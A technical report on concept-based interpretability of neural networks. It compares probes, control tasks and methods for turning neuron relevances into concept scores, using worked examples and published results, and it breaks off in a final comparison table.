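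The boundary between "present" and "absent" is the flat surface where w · a + b = 0. The vector w is perpendicular to this surface, and Kim and colleagues named it the concept activation vector (CAV). *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) takes this vector to point in the direction of the concept, up to a sign. Scaled to length 1, the CAV for "stripes" is about (0.93, 0.12, 0.35). A step along it raises the classifier's score more than an equally long step in any other direction, but adding stripes to a photograph may move the activations in a different direction.

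The size of a weight also depends on the scale of the neuron's activations. If a neuron's activations were ten times smaller, its weight would have to be ten times larger to have the same effect. Researchers therefore often standardise the activations first. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed from the training examples only. A weight then measures the effect of a one-standard-deviation change in the neuron's activation.

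### Choosing the examples

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that building a labelled dataset for a single concept can take substantial human effort, and that probing can find only concepts that researchers have already thought of and defined precisely. Existing labels may also be unreliable; Ribeiro and colleagues relabelled part of CUB, a widely used set of bird photographs, because its attribute labels are noisy. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) instead collects examples with the help of WordNet and Wikidata, two databases that record how concepts are related.

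A concept classifier's weights depend as much on the negative examples as on the positive ones. Suppose one neuron averages 4 on striped images and 0 on all others, while another averages 4 on anything patterned and 0 on plain surfaces. If the negatives are plain surfaces, both neurons separate them from the striped images equally well, and subtracting the negatives' mean activations from those of the striped images gives (4, 4). If the negatives are spotted fabrics, the difference is (4, 0), and the pattern neuron gets no weight. Both classifiers could still be perfectly accurate on new images of the kind they were trained on.

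Negative examples should resemble the positive ones in everything except the concept. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) builds text examples from templates written without any particular concept in mind, which makes it harder for the classifier to infer the label from incidental wording. For the concept "this image has a caption", *Cause and Effect*, by Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili, shuffled the pixels of photographs before adding the captions, so that the classifier could not use the original scenes.

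Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili also found errors in ready-made concept classifiers for a network that recognises places. When they sorted 10,000 photographs by each classifier's output, the classifiers for "sheep", "cow" and "elephant" all responded most strongly to dirt fields, such as a horse race track. An earlier explanation method that relied on these classifiers had ranked "elephant" as the fifth most important concept for the class "raft". Looking at the top-ranked images would have exposed the error and requires no extra labels.

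Accuracy alone may not reveal that a classifier relies on spurious correlations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) built classifiers to exploit such correlations and found that these classifiers were almost as accurate as ordinary ones.

### Regularisation and pooling

When neurons are correlated, many sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions. Regularisation selects among them by adding a penalty to the training loss. The L1 penalty is proportional to Σ|w_i| and the L2 penalty to Σw_i².

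Suppose neuron B always has 1.1 times the activation of neuron A, and the classifier's weights must satisfy w_A + 1.1w_B = 1. The L1 penalty is smallest when B has a weight of 0.91 and A has a weight of zero. The L2 penalty is smallest when A has a weight of 0.45 and B has 0.50. Both sets of weights give identical predictions, so comparing their accuracy can't show which is better. If A were slightly stronger than B, the L1 solution would switch entirely to A, whereas the L2 weights would change only a little.

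An L1 penalty gives a short, readable list of neurons, but a neuron missing from the list may still encode the concept. An L2 penalty includes neurons that duplicate others, but spreads small weights over much of the layer. Since a concept score may depend on these weights, any report of the score should state the type and strength of the penalty. Researchers usually tune the strength for accuracy, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for their L2 classifier by searching from 0.01 to 100.

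Two methods can be equally accurate and still assign different weights to the neurons. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin, had almost identical AUCs in the second half of the network. The difference in mean activations reached an AUC of only 0.77 for sex. It ignores correlations between neurons, which the other two methods can take into account.

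In convolutional networks, the weights also depend on **pooling**, the rule that turns a channel's map into one number. Suppose that on striped images, channel A is 10 in one of its 49 locations and 0 elsewhere, while channel B is 1 everywhere. On other images, both are 0 everywhere. For striped images, averaging over the locations gives 0.2 for A and 1 for B, while taking the maximum gives 10 for A and 1 for B. Without standardisation, an L2 classifier gives more weight to B after averaging and to A after taking the maximum.

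A researcher can also skip pooling and give every location in each channel its own weight. With 512 channels of 49 locations each, the classifier then has 25,088 weights, or 49 per channel instead of one. If most of the training images have stripes on the left, the classifier may favour locations on the left.

The same question arises for text, because a transformer computes separate activations for every token (a word or part of a word). *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* averages the activations over all tokens, whereas *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) uses only those of the last token. If a neuron is active on a single word in the middle of a sentence, the weight the classifier gives it can depend on which method is used.

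### Concepts without a flat boundary

Training a network to separate classes does not necessarily make its concepts separable by a flat boundary. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with tigers, zebras, lions and cows. If the four classes lie at the corners of a square, with tigers at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1), a straight line can separate any single class from the rest, but not the striped animals from the others. For any linear classifier, the tiger and zebra scores add up to twice the bias, and so do the lion and cow scores, so the first two cannot both be positive while the other two are both negative.

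Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a **concept activation region (CAR)**. They measure the similarity of two activation lists with a kernel, such as exp(−γ‖a − a′‖²), which decreases as the distance between the lists grows. The concept density at a point is its average similarity to the positives minus its average similarity to the negatives. With γ = 0.5, the density is 0.37 at the tiger and zebra corners and −0.37 at the other two, so its sign identifies the striped animals. In practice, they use this kernel to fit a support vector classifier, which needs only some of the examples to draw the boundary.

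Crabbé and van der Schaar compared kernel classifiers with linear ones on networks for handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds, using 200 positives, 200 negatives and 100 test examples per concept. The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate, especially in the deeper layers. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the gap partly to dimension, since linear separation is easier in the larger early layers. But easier separation only helps a classifier fit the training examples, so it cannot fully explain the accuracy on new ones.

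The region fits better, but it doesn't give each neuron a single weight for the concept. In the square, a higher value of neuron 1 is evidence for stripes when neuron 2 is positive and against them when neuron 2 is negative. A researcher can still compute the slope of the density with respect to each neuron, but the slopes change from input to input. The kernel also depends only on distances, so rotating the whole activation space leaves the region's predictions unchanged. Crabbé and van der Schaar present this as an advantage, because the explanation then depends only on the geometry of the layer. It is a drawback for a method that scores individual neurons, because the classifier doesn't favour the neurons' own axes over any others.

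*Cause and Effect* builds its concept classifier by copying the upper part of the network and adding a new output for "present" or "absent". Training starts from the network's own weights, so it needs fewer examples. In one test, the network AlexNet learned to tell dogs from cats in photographs captioned with the right word, so a "cat" caption ruled out the class "dog". At the third layer, the copied classifier detected this relationship, scoring 0.78 and 0.89 on two measures where 0.5 means no relationship. With a linear classifier, all the possible relationships scored about the same.

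The copy can therefore find concepts in early layers that a linear classifier misses. However, its weights change during training, so it may combine neurons in ways the original network does not. It also has several layers of weights, and its gradient for a neuron varies with the input, as the kernel classifier's does.

| Classifier | What it can fit | What it gives for one neuron |
|---|---|---|
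| Linear with L1 | A flat boundary, using few neurons | One weight, often zero even if the neuron carries the concept |
| Linear with L2 | A flat boundary | One weight, shared with correlated neurons |
| Kernel (CAR) | Several separate clusters | A slope that changes with the input |
| Copy of the upper network | Whatever that structure can learn from the examples | A gradient that changes with the input |

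A linear classifier is the natural starting point for turning neuron relevances into concept scores because it has one weight per neuron. If a kernel classifier is much more accurate on the same layer, the linear weights describe only part of how the layer encodes the concept.

### Probes that memorise

A flexible classifier can also be accurate because it has learned the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by training the same kind of probe on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, each word in the vocabulary is randomly given one of 45 tags and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "walk" might be labelled an adjective in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. **Selectivity** is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on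 the random ones.

For example, a memorising probe could identify each word and look up the tag it most often had in training. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test words also occurred in the training data. Most words nearly always have the same tag, so the lookup tags 874 of them correctly. It also guesses 10 of the 50 new words correctly, for a respectable-looking accuracy of 88.4%. With random labels, every word has exactly one tag, so the lookup gets all 950 right and perhaps one of the new words, for an accuracy of 95.1%. The selectivity is therefore −6.7 points. A probe that recognised grammar but could not identify words would perform at about chance on the random labels.

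Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, an early language model built from recurrent networks. These are their results for its first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
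| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it was far better at memorising the random tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reduce this memorisation, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units did, with almost no loss of accuracy on the real tags. Even the linear probe learned most of the random tags, so linearity alone does not prevent memorisation.

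Random labels must be assigned according to whatever feature the probe might memorise, which is not always the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would recover a result when patched into a model. States from early positions in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gave all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by a mean of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

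Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, so it appeared to be the least selective probe in the study. Other tests in the study suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a random task measures only the probe's capacity, because the model's representations may already contain what the task requires, such as the identity of each word.

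A classifier can be highly selective and still have learned the wrong concept. For example, an "elephant" classifier that responds to dirt fields does well on the real labels and poorly on random ones, because random labels have nothing to do with dirt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far in taking high selectivity to indicate that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Control tasks can detect memorisation, but finding a confound requires better examples or a look at the top-ranked inputs.

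### Choosing the layer

The classifier and the perturbation have to use the same layer, and researchers often pick the one where the classifier is most accurate. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that this may only be the layer where the positive and negative examples differ most in surface form. Its method instead follows the concept's direction from layer to layer and chooses a layer based on where the direction settles.

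Hewitt and Liang show that a small difference in accuracy may mean little. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on the second, but its selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0) than on the second (31.4). The probe may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there. A probe on an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors was almost as accurate, at 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6.

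No single layer suits every concept. Jin, Yu and colleagues, in *Exploring Concept Depth*, propose that language models typically acquire more complex concepts in deeper layers, but the pattern is not entirely regular. In Gemma-2-2B, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found the strongest representation of truthfulness in the middle layers, while toxicity and sentiment consolidated later. Probe scores for reasoning fell below their starting level between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15.

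*Concept Probing* (Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) automates the choice of layer for each concept by comparing how informative and how regular each layer's representations are with respect to that concept. This is a sensible way to find a layer where a probe can recognise the concept well, but it doesn't identify where the network uses the concept.

*Cause and Effect* starts at the last layer and works backwards until the concept classifier is accurate. Earlier layers can be necessary because a network that recognises doctors, for example, may distinguish a stethoscope from other medical instruments in an earlier layer but not in its last. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* chose layer 9 because changing the concept there had a strong effect while doing relatively little damage to the network's performance. This criterion suits an importance score better because it involves an intervention.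 When several layers seem suitable, computing the scores at each shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

### What high accuracy establishes

If a classifier is accurate on new inputs, a well-chosen control task rules out memorisation, and the examples contain no shortcut, then that type of classifier can detect the concept from the layer's activations on inputs like those in the test set. This does not show that the network itself uses the concept.

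Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer, then trained linear classifiers on its second-to-last layer to recognise the five grades that doctors use to describe how likely the cancer is to spread. The classifiers were right 90% to 100% of the time, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had discovered the grades by itself. But doctors compute the grade from two Gleason scores, and the network received both as inputs, so a layer that merely passed them on could give the same result. Crabbé and van der Schaar also report that the network associates higher grades with higher mortality, but their measure is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the concept's region. This measure doesn't use the part of the network after the layer, so it would be the same even if that part made no use of the grades.

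Even when the network uses a concept, an accurate classifier may rely on neurons that don't affect the output. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal for stripes, but only one is connected to the output. An L1 classifier can put all its weight on the unconnected neuron and still recognise stripes perfectly. That neuron's relevance is zero, so a concept score that combined relevances with the classifier's weights would give stripes no importance, although the network depends on them.

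## Turning neuron relevances into concept scores with labels and classifier weights

After each neuron's relevance is computed, a mapping rule turns the relevances into concept scores. In the zebra example, this rule was I_c = Σ_i m_ci r_i, where r_i is the relevance of neuron i and m_ci is the share of that relevance assigned to concept c. The simplest methods give each neuron a single label, so all of its relevance goes to one concept. Others derive the shares from the weights of concept classifiers, or use descriptions of the classes to learn how neurons relate to concepts. A few methods don't use shares and instead perturb the neurons tied to a concept.

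The three neurons had relevances of 3, −1 and 1.5, and splitting each relevance between the concepts according to the classifier weights gave 2.95 for stripes and 0.55 for grass. We could instead label each neuron with the concept that has the larger weight. Neuron 1 is then "stripes" and neuron 2 is "grass", but neuron 3 has the same weight for both. Labeling it "stripes" gives scores of 4.5 for stripes and −1 for grass, while labeling it "grass" gives 3 and 0.5. All three pairs of scores add up to the logit of 3.5, so we can't use the total to tell which is right.

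### Treating each channel as a concept

In Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), every channel of a convolutional network counts as one concept. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* calls this a simplification, since a concept may also occupy a set of channels. CRP modifies layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network:

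1. Choose an output, such as "dog", and a channel, such as one that responds to fur.
2. Pass the output score back to the channel's layer as usual.
3. Keep the relevance of the chosen channel and set the relevance of all the others in that layer to zero.
4. Pass what remains down to the pixels.

With the notation used earlier for LRP, the step below the chosen channel becomes

R_i = Σ_j δ_j (a_i w_ij / Σ_k a_k w_kj) R_j,

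where δ_j is 1 for the chosen channel and 0 for the others. The result is a map of the pixels through which the channel contributed. In the zebra example, choosing neuron 1 keeps its relevance of 3 and passes 4.5 to neuron p and −1.5 to neuron q, which still add up to 3. As long as every step preserves the total, the pixels of the map add up to the channel's own relevance. CRP therefore shows where a channel contributed, but the size of the contribution is the same as in ordinary LRP.

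People still have to name the channel, usually by looking at the images that activate it most. The CRP paper instead selects the images on which the channel is most relevant to a chosen class, which can lead to a different name. In the image network VGG-16, a group of channels responded to a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The most activating images suggested that these channels encoded white strokes, but the most relevant images showed that the network used them for written characters.

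To test whether the watermark mattered, the researchers set the 20 channels most relevant to it to zero, one after another. The network's confidence showed that these channels helped it recognise the safe but were not essential. One of them, channel 361, also helped the network recognise several other classes whose training photographs had similar watermarks, including "whistle", "mop" and "can opener". But it also responded to whiskers in photographs of pumas and threads in photographs of spiderwebs. If its only label were "watermark", its relevance for "puma" would suggest that the network recognises pumas by watermarks.

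Channels with the same label can also have relevances of opposite sign. Four channels in another VGG-16 network responded to buttons or keys. For "remote control", the two that responded most strongly to round buttons had positive relevance, and one that responded most strongly to keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were almost reversed. The fourth channel had little relevance for either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard". If all four had the label "button", their relevances would partly cancel, and the concept could look unimportant in a network that uses button shape to tell two classes apart.

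A user study tested whether CRP helps people learn something true about a network. The researchers trained one network to rely on a black border around its images and another to ignore it. They then recruited 25 people online for each explanation method and asked them whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP maps and example images, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. The next best method, Grad-CAM, which highlights important regions without naming concepts, reached 74.9% and 52.6%. These results are good evidence that showing channels separately helps people notice a known artefact, but the study didn't test whether the relevance assigned to each channel was the right size.

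### Automatic labels

Naming thousands of neurons by eye takes too long, so later methods use a vision-language model such as CLIP. These models turn images and text into vectors, and a picture and a matching description get similar vectors. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use one in the following way:

1. Collect the images that activate a neuron most strongly (30 were enough in their ImageNet experiments) and use CRP to crop each one to the part that matters to the neuron.
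2. Turn the crops into vectors and average them.
3. Measure the similarity between this average and the vector of each candidate label, and subtract the similarity to an empty label.
4. Give the neuron the label with the best result, or no label if none fits better than the empty one.
5. Use CRP to measure the neuron's relevance to a prediction.

The output is a list of neurons, each with a relevance and possibly a label. Researchers can sort the labels into those that should matter to a class and those that should not. In ResNet50, an image network, the neurons relevant to "ox" included some for curved horns and short, rough fur, but also some for palm trees, carts and Indian people. Researchers also need to inspect relevant neurons without labels, since these may encode concepts nobody thought to list.

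Dreyer and colleagues tested the finding about oxen on generated images that showed the unwanted features without an ox. They measured how well the "ox" logit separated these images from real photographs of oxen. The separation was almost perfect (AUC above 0.98) for images with only one of the three features. For images with all three, which showed an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, the AUC fell to 0.91, and the network ranked "ox" among its top five classes more than half of the time. The features therefore raise the score for "ox" when they occur together, but the experiment does not show how much each one contributes to the score on an ordinary photograph.

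Dreyer and colleagues got a less favourable result when they labelled the neurons of a VGG-16 network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in close-up images of skin. Neurons for red skin and blue plasters were highly relevant to the "not melanoma" class, and neurons for rulers were slightly more relevant to "melanoma". They then removed all 40 of the layer's 512 neurons that they had labelled as spurious. Accuracy on images without artefacts improved slightly, but the network remained highly sensitive to the artefacts. Adding a red tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless spots by more than 20%. Only retraining, with artefacts pasted onto random images, made it much less sensitive.

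The most likely explanation is that many of the remaining 472 neurons also carried some information about redness. A rule that gives each neuron one label counts none of their relevance towards "red skin", so the concept's score is too low. But a tint changes the whole image, so it may also have disturbed the network in other ways.

Averaging the image vectors also causes a problem for polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron responds to birds and cars, and CLIP's vectors for the two are at right angles. The average of equally many bird and car images has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so the neuron looks moderately related to both, and a small difference in the mix of images determines its label. To detect such cases, Dreyer and colleagues split a neuron's images into two clusters and measure how much the clusters' averages differ in direction. In user studies with over 218 participants,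 this and two related measures correlated with human judgements at more than 0.74. The clustering measure is useful for flagging polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't divide a neuron's relevance between the two concepts.

Ahn, Kim and Kim, in *WWW*, allow a neuron to have several labels. They score each candidate by its average similarity to the neuron's most activating images, after subtracting the similarity of a neutral phrase such as "a photo of". The neuron keeps every label whose score exceeds a fixed fraction of the highest one. If the fraction is 0.95 and the best score is 0.20, for example, all labels above 0.19 remain. To measure the neuron's contribution to a class score f, they use

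|a_i · ∂f/∂a_i|,

which they describe as an approximation to a Shapley value. It is gradient times activation without the sign. In the zebra example, the contributions would be 3, 1 and 1.5. Neuron 2 lowers the logit by 1, but its contribution looks the same as that of a neuron that raises it by 1. The contributions also add up to 5.5 instead of 3.5. They can show which labelled neurons had a large effect, but not whether a concept counted for or against the prediction.

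### Testing the labels

Neuron labels are hard to test because the correct label for most neurons is unknown. Ahn and colleagues therefore used the final layer of a ResNet-50 network, where each neuron is the logit of one class and the class name is the correct label. When the method chose from the 1,000 class names, 95.5% of its labels matched exactly. With about 80,000 nouns as candidates, the rate fell to 64.5%, compared with 45.6% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method. With 1,200 general concepts, it was only 9.1%, presumably because the list lacked most of the class names. These results show that the method can find a neuron's meaning if the candidates include it. But hidden neurons need not represent a single concept, unlike final-layer neurons, which are each trained to represent one class.

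Kuroki and Yamasaki tested whether a hidden-layer channel associated with a concept was active in the right part of an image. They used images with outlines around labelled objects, parts, colours and materials, and checked for activity inside the concept's outline. Their measure is 0 for a random region and 1 for an ideal one, and they counted a result above 0.5 as a hit. For ResNet50, the best-matching channel produced a hit in 4.8% of cases with WWW and 10.5% with CLIP-Dissect. Their own method, CE-FAM, which combines several channels for each concept, reached 14.9%.

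All three rates are low, though an outline test can be strict, since a channel that detects only a dog's nose covers little of the dog. The comparison also comes from the developers of the winning method. Even so, it suggests that a score that uses one label per hidden channel will often use a label that doesn't match where the channel is active.

Another way to test a label is to find inputs that match it and measure how often they activate the neuron. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports a neuron with an activation rate of 0.26 for one inferred label and 0.98 for another. If a researcher chose the worse label, all of the neuron's relevance would go to a concept that usually fails to activate it. A high rate is necessary for a good label but not sufficient, because a neuron that is active on nearly every input would have a high rate for any label, so the test also needs inputs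 that don't match the label.

### Classifier weights as shares

Linguistic correlation analysis, which Dalvi and colleagues published in 2019, starts from the concept instead of the neuron. They trained a linear classifier for a linguistic property, with L1 and L2 penalties, and ranked the neurons by the absolute values of their weights. A researcher can keep the top neurons that together account for a chosen percentage of the total weight. For "stripes" in the zebra example, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.3, which total 1.2. Neuron 1 has 67% of the weight, neuron 3 has 25% and neuron 2 has 8%, so a threshold of 90% keeps neurons 1 and 3.

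This gives a ranking for each concept but no concept score. To get a score, the researcher has to combine the weights with relevances, and there are two natural ways to turn weights into shares. The example at the start of this report compared the weights of different concepts for the same neuron. Linguistic correlation analysis compares the weights of different neurons for the same concept. The second comparison gives stripes a score of

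0.67 × 3 + 0.08 × (−1) + 0.25 × 1.5 ≈ 2.29,

and the same calculation for grass, with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, gives 0.72.

| How the weights become shares | Stripes | Grass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron's shares add up to 1 | 2.95 | 0.55 | 3.5 |
| Each concept's shares add up to 1 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 3.01 |

When each neuron's shares add up to 1, the scores depend on both which other concepts are on the list and how strongly the researcher penalised each classifier. Suppose a weaker penalty doubles the weights and the constant of the "stripes" classifier. Its boundary hasn't moved, so it still classifies every input the same way, but its shares of the three neurons rise from 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 to 0.89, 0.33 and 0.67, and the score for stripes rises from 2.95 to 3.33.

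When each concept's shares add up to 1, neither doubling the weights nor adding another concept changes the score for stripes. But the score is a weighted average of relevances, so it does not measure how much of the logit comes from stripes. If the relevance and the classifier's weight are spread over 700 similar neurons, the score is close to the relevance of one neuron, no matter how much the 700 contribute together.

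Negative weights complicate both versions. If a neuron has a weight of 0.5 for one concept and −0.5 for another, the weights add up to zero and the shares are undefined. Using absolute values avoids this, but then a neuron whose activity is evidence against stripes counts towards stripes as much as one whose activity is evidence for them.

The ranking shows which neurons a classifier relies on to detect the concept. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments with tense suggest that a large weight is at best weak evidence that the network uses the neuron for the concept.

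### Shapley values in the concept classifier

In HINT, Wang and colleagues replace the weights of a linear concept classifier with each neuron's Shapley value in that classifier. They estimate these values as follows:

1. For each image and concept, use the network's gradients to find the locations in a layer that matter most to the concept, and treat the rest as background.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the concept's locations from those of the other concepts and the background.
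3. Choose a random group of neurons S, replace the activations of all the others with random values, and retrain the classifier.
4. Restore neuron d as well, retrain again, and record the change in the classifier's confidence at each location.
5. Repeat with new groups and average the changes.

With M random groups and N locations, the score of neuron d for the concept is

φ_d = (1/MN) Σ_r | Σ_S [L_{S∪d}(r) − L_S(r)] |,

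where L_S(r) is the confidence at location r of the classifier that has only the neurons in S to work with. The absolute value keeps a rise in confidence where the concept is present from cancelling a fall where it is absent. It also means that the scores don't have to add up to anything in particular.

Suppose neurons A and B carry the same signal. At a location that shows the concept, the classifier's confidence is 0.9 with either or both of them and 0.5 with neither. An L1 classifier could put all its weight on A and none on B. In HINT, adding A raises the confidence by 0.4 if B is missing and does not change it if B is present. If both cases are equally common, A and B each score 0.2 at that location. HINT's scores therefore show that B also carries the concept, which the L1 weights would not show.

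Wang and colleagues applied HINT to concepts at several levels of generality, such as "animal", "mammal" and "canine". In a late layer of the image network VGG-19, neuron 445 contributed more than any other neuron to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and was among the main contributors to "canine" and "bird". The network had learned features that these classes share, although its training labels were only for specific classes such as "husky". Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because any neuron that detects dogs also helps separate mammals from plants.

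Concept scores also need care when concepts are nested. If neuron 445 had a relevance of 2, it would be reasonable to count those 2 points towards "mammal" and also towards "animal", because every mammal is an animal. Adding the two scores together would be wrong, and splitting the relevance between them would make "animal" look less important just because "mammal" was on the list.

Other overlaps were less expected. Neuron 199 contributed to both "bird" and "car", and the "bird" classifier responded to the wheels of cars.

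To test the scores, Wang and colleagues trained concept classifiers on only the highest-scoring neurons and used them to locate objects. A location counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by more than half. On photographs of birds, an "animal" classifier trained on the top 10% of a VGG-16 layer's 512 neurons was correct 66.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the top 80%. In ResNet50, using the top 80% instead of the top 10% raised accuracy from 60.2% to 80.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that few neurons in VGG-16 carry the concept, while most in ResNet50 do.

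That result would also be possible if any 10% of VGG-16's neurons were enough. In a second experiment, however, classifiers that used the 20 neurons with the highest Shapley values located objects better than classifiers that used the 20 neurons with the largest weights or 20 random neurons. This supports the claims that Shapley values can find neurons that carry a concept and that weights can miss some of them.

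However, both the score and the test concern the concept classifier, so φ_d doesn't measure how the network's prediction depends on neuron d. The network's output is used only at the start, when its gradients select the locations. A neuron can have the highest HINT score for "mammal" and zero relevance for every class. HINT can supply the shares m_ci, but the relevances r_i have to come from perturbing the network itself.

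### Learning the link from descriptions of classes

Selvaraju, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2018), in *Choose Your Neuron*, link concepts to neuron importances directly, without training a classifier on activations. They start from a list of attributes for each class, such as "has a yellow throat". For a neuron n and a class c, they define importance as the gradient of the class score o_c with respect to the neuron's activation, averaged over the locations in the channel:

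α_n = average of ∂o_c/∂a_n.

They then learn a matrix W that predicts the importances α of all neurons in a layer from the attributes k of the class. Training minimises 1 − cos(Wk, α), so the predicted importances have to be in the right proportions, but their overall scale doesn't matter. They also learn a second matrix that predicts attributes from importances. To name a neuron, they give this matrix an importance of 1 for that neuron and 0 for all others, and take the attribute with the highest score.

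The gradient leaves out how active the neuron is. In the zebra example, the gradients are 1.5, −1 and 0.5 for every photograph, with or without stripes, so they measure how much each neuron would matter if it were active. In a real network for recognising animals, importance rankings were also similar within a class. Across 10,000 images, their average correlation was 0.817 for images of the same class and 0.076 for images of different classes. The method is therefore better suited to explaining what a class depends on than to explaining a single prediction.

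When Selvaraju and colleagues predicted neuron importances for classes left out of W's training, the rank correlation with the true importances was only 0.2 to 0.5. These rough predictions were still useful for adding new classes to a network without showing it any images of them. The researchers used each new class's attributes to predict which neurons should matter, then adjusted the new output weights until those neurons mattered.

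With a fine-tuned VGG-16 and 50 animal species, the extended network recognised 35.3% of the images of new species and 75.5% of those of familiar ones. The harmonic mean of the two is 48.1%, compared with at most 42.6% for two rival methods in any of four network set-ups. On 200 bird species, the harmonic mean was 37.0%, compared with at most 36.0% for the rivals. The method did worse than its rivals in some of the other set-ups. On the animals, for example, its harmonic mean was 27.5% with a ResNet101 that had not been fine-tuned, compared with 42.3% for the better rival.

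Recognizing new species is stronger evidence than a plausible neuron name, because a meaningless link between attributes and neurons would not produce working classifiers. But it supports only the predicted patterns as a whole, not the role of each attribute. The animal dataset has 85 attributes, but the researchers could fit W on only 35 classes after leaving out the new species and five others. Infinitely many choices of W therefore give the same predictions for those 35 classes but different importances for individual attributes.

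A test of the attributes themselves has a similar weakness. On the bird dataset, the attributes that the second matrix scored highest for an image included 83.9% of the image's true attributes. But importances are nearly the same for all images of a species and very different between species, so the matrix could identify the species from the importances and return the attributes that usually go with it. It could list "yellow throat" for a yellow-throated bird even if the network recognised the bird only by its beak.

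### Perturbing the channels tied to a concept

CE-FAM masks the channels on which a concept depends instead of dividing the relevance of each neuron. To find these channels, Kuroki and Yamasaki add a branch to the image classifier that reads the average activation of every channel in several layers. They train the branch to reproduce the vectors that CLIP gives to the same images. The similarity between the branch's vector and CLIP's vector for a word such as "feather" is then a prediction of whether the concept is present. The contribution of the concept to a class score comes from four further steps:

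1. Compute the gradient β_k of the concept prediction with respect to each channel k.
2. Rank the channels of a layer by β_k times their activation, and keep the top ones (20, for example).
3. Replace the activations of these channels one after another with the average activation of the whole layer, and record how far the class score falls.
4. Plot the fall against the number of channels replaced, and take the area under the curve as the contribution.

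If the class score rises, the contribution is negative. To choose the layer, CE-FAM applies the same procedure to the concept prediction and takes the layer where masking lowers that prediction most. A channel can belong to several concepts, and neurons do not have to be labeled.

Under this rule, CE-FAM scores depend on how far a channel's activation is from the layer's average, and they can count a shared channel more than once. In the zebra example, the three activations are 2, 1 and 3, so their average is 2. Neuron 1 ranks first for "stripes" because its weight times its activation is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Replacing its activation with the average changes nothing, although setting it to zero would lower the logit by 3. Neuron 3 ranks second, and replacing its activation of 3 with 2 lowers the logit by 0.5. Neuron 3 also ranks first for "grass", so the same drop of 0.5 counts in full towards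 that concept as well.

The class score in CE-FAM is also a probability, so a very confident prediction can hide a concept's effect.

Kuroki and Yamasaki's main experiments test whether CE-FAM finds the right region for a concept. With the best of four candidate regions counted for each method, CE-FAM scored a hit in 24.7% of cases on ResNet50, compared with 19.9% for CLIP-Dissect and 11.4% for WWW. It was better for objects, parts and materials but worse for colours, where it scored 11.4% and CLIP-Dissect 27.0%. Its advantage was much larger in a vision transformer, where it scored 78.3% with object names as concepts and the two methods that use single channels scored less than 5%. These results support linking a concept to several channels, at least for complex concepts, but they don't test the contributions.

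Kuroki and Yamasaki point out that no ground truth exists for the contributions, so they had to rely on examples. In one, ResNet50 had mistaken an indigo bunting for a goldfinch, and CE-FAM gave "yellow" a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting". When the researchers covered the yellow parts of the photograph, the network classified the bird correctly. This test confirms the sign of one contribution without using the masked channels that produced it, but it provides little evidence about the size of that contribution or how often such scores are right.

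NEAT, which turns off neurons in language models, averages the example texts into one concept vector so that it doesn't have to repeat the search for every text. This saves computation but hides differences between the texts, so a neuron that matters to only a few of them can be hard to find. NEAT looks for neurons that affect the concept, so a further experiment is needed to test whether a particular prediction depends on them.

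The methods make different assumptions about a neuron, and only some measure its effect on the network's output. Those that do still link the neuron to a concept based on what the neuron encodes or how people describe the classes.

| Method | Assumption about a neuron | Encoding or use |
|---|---|---|
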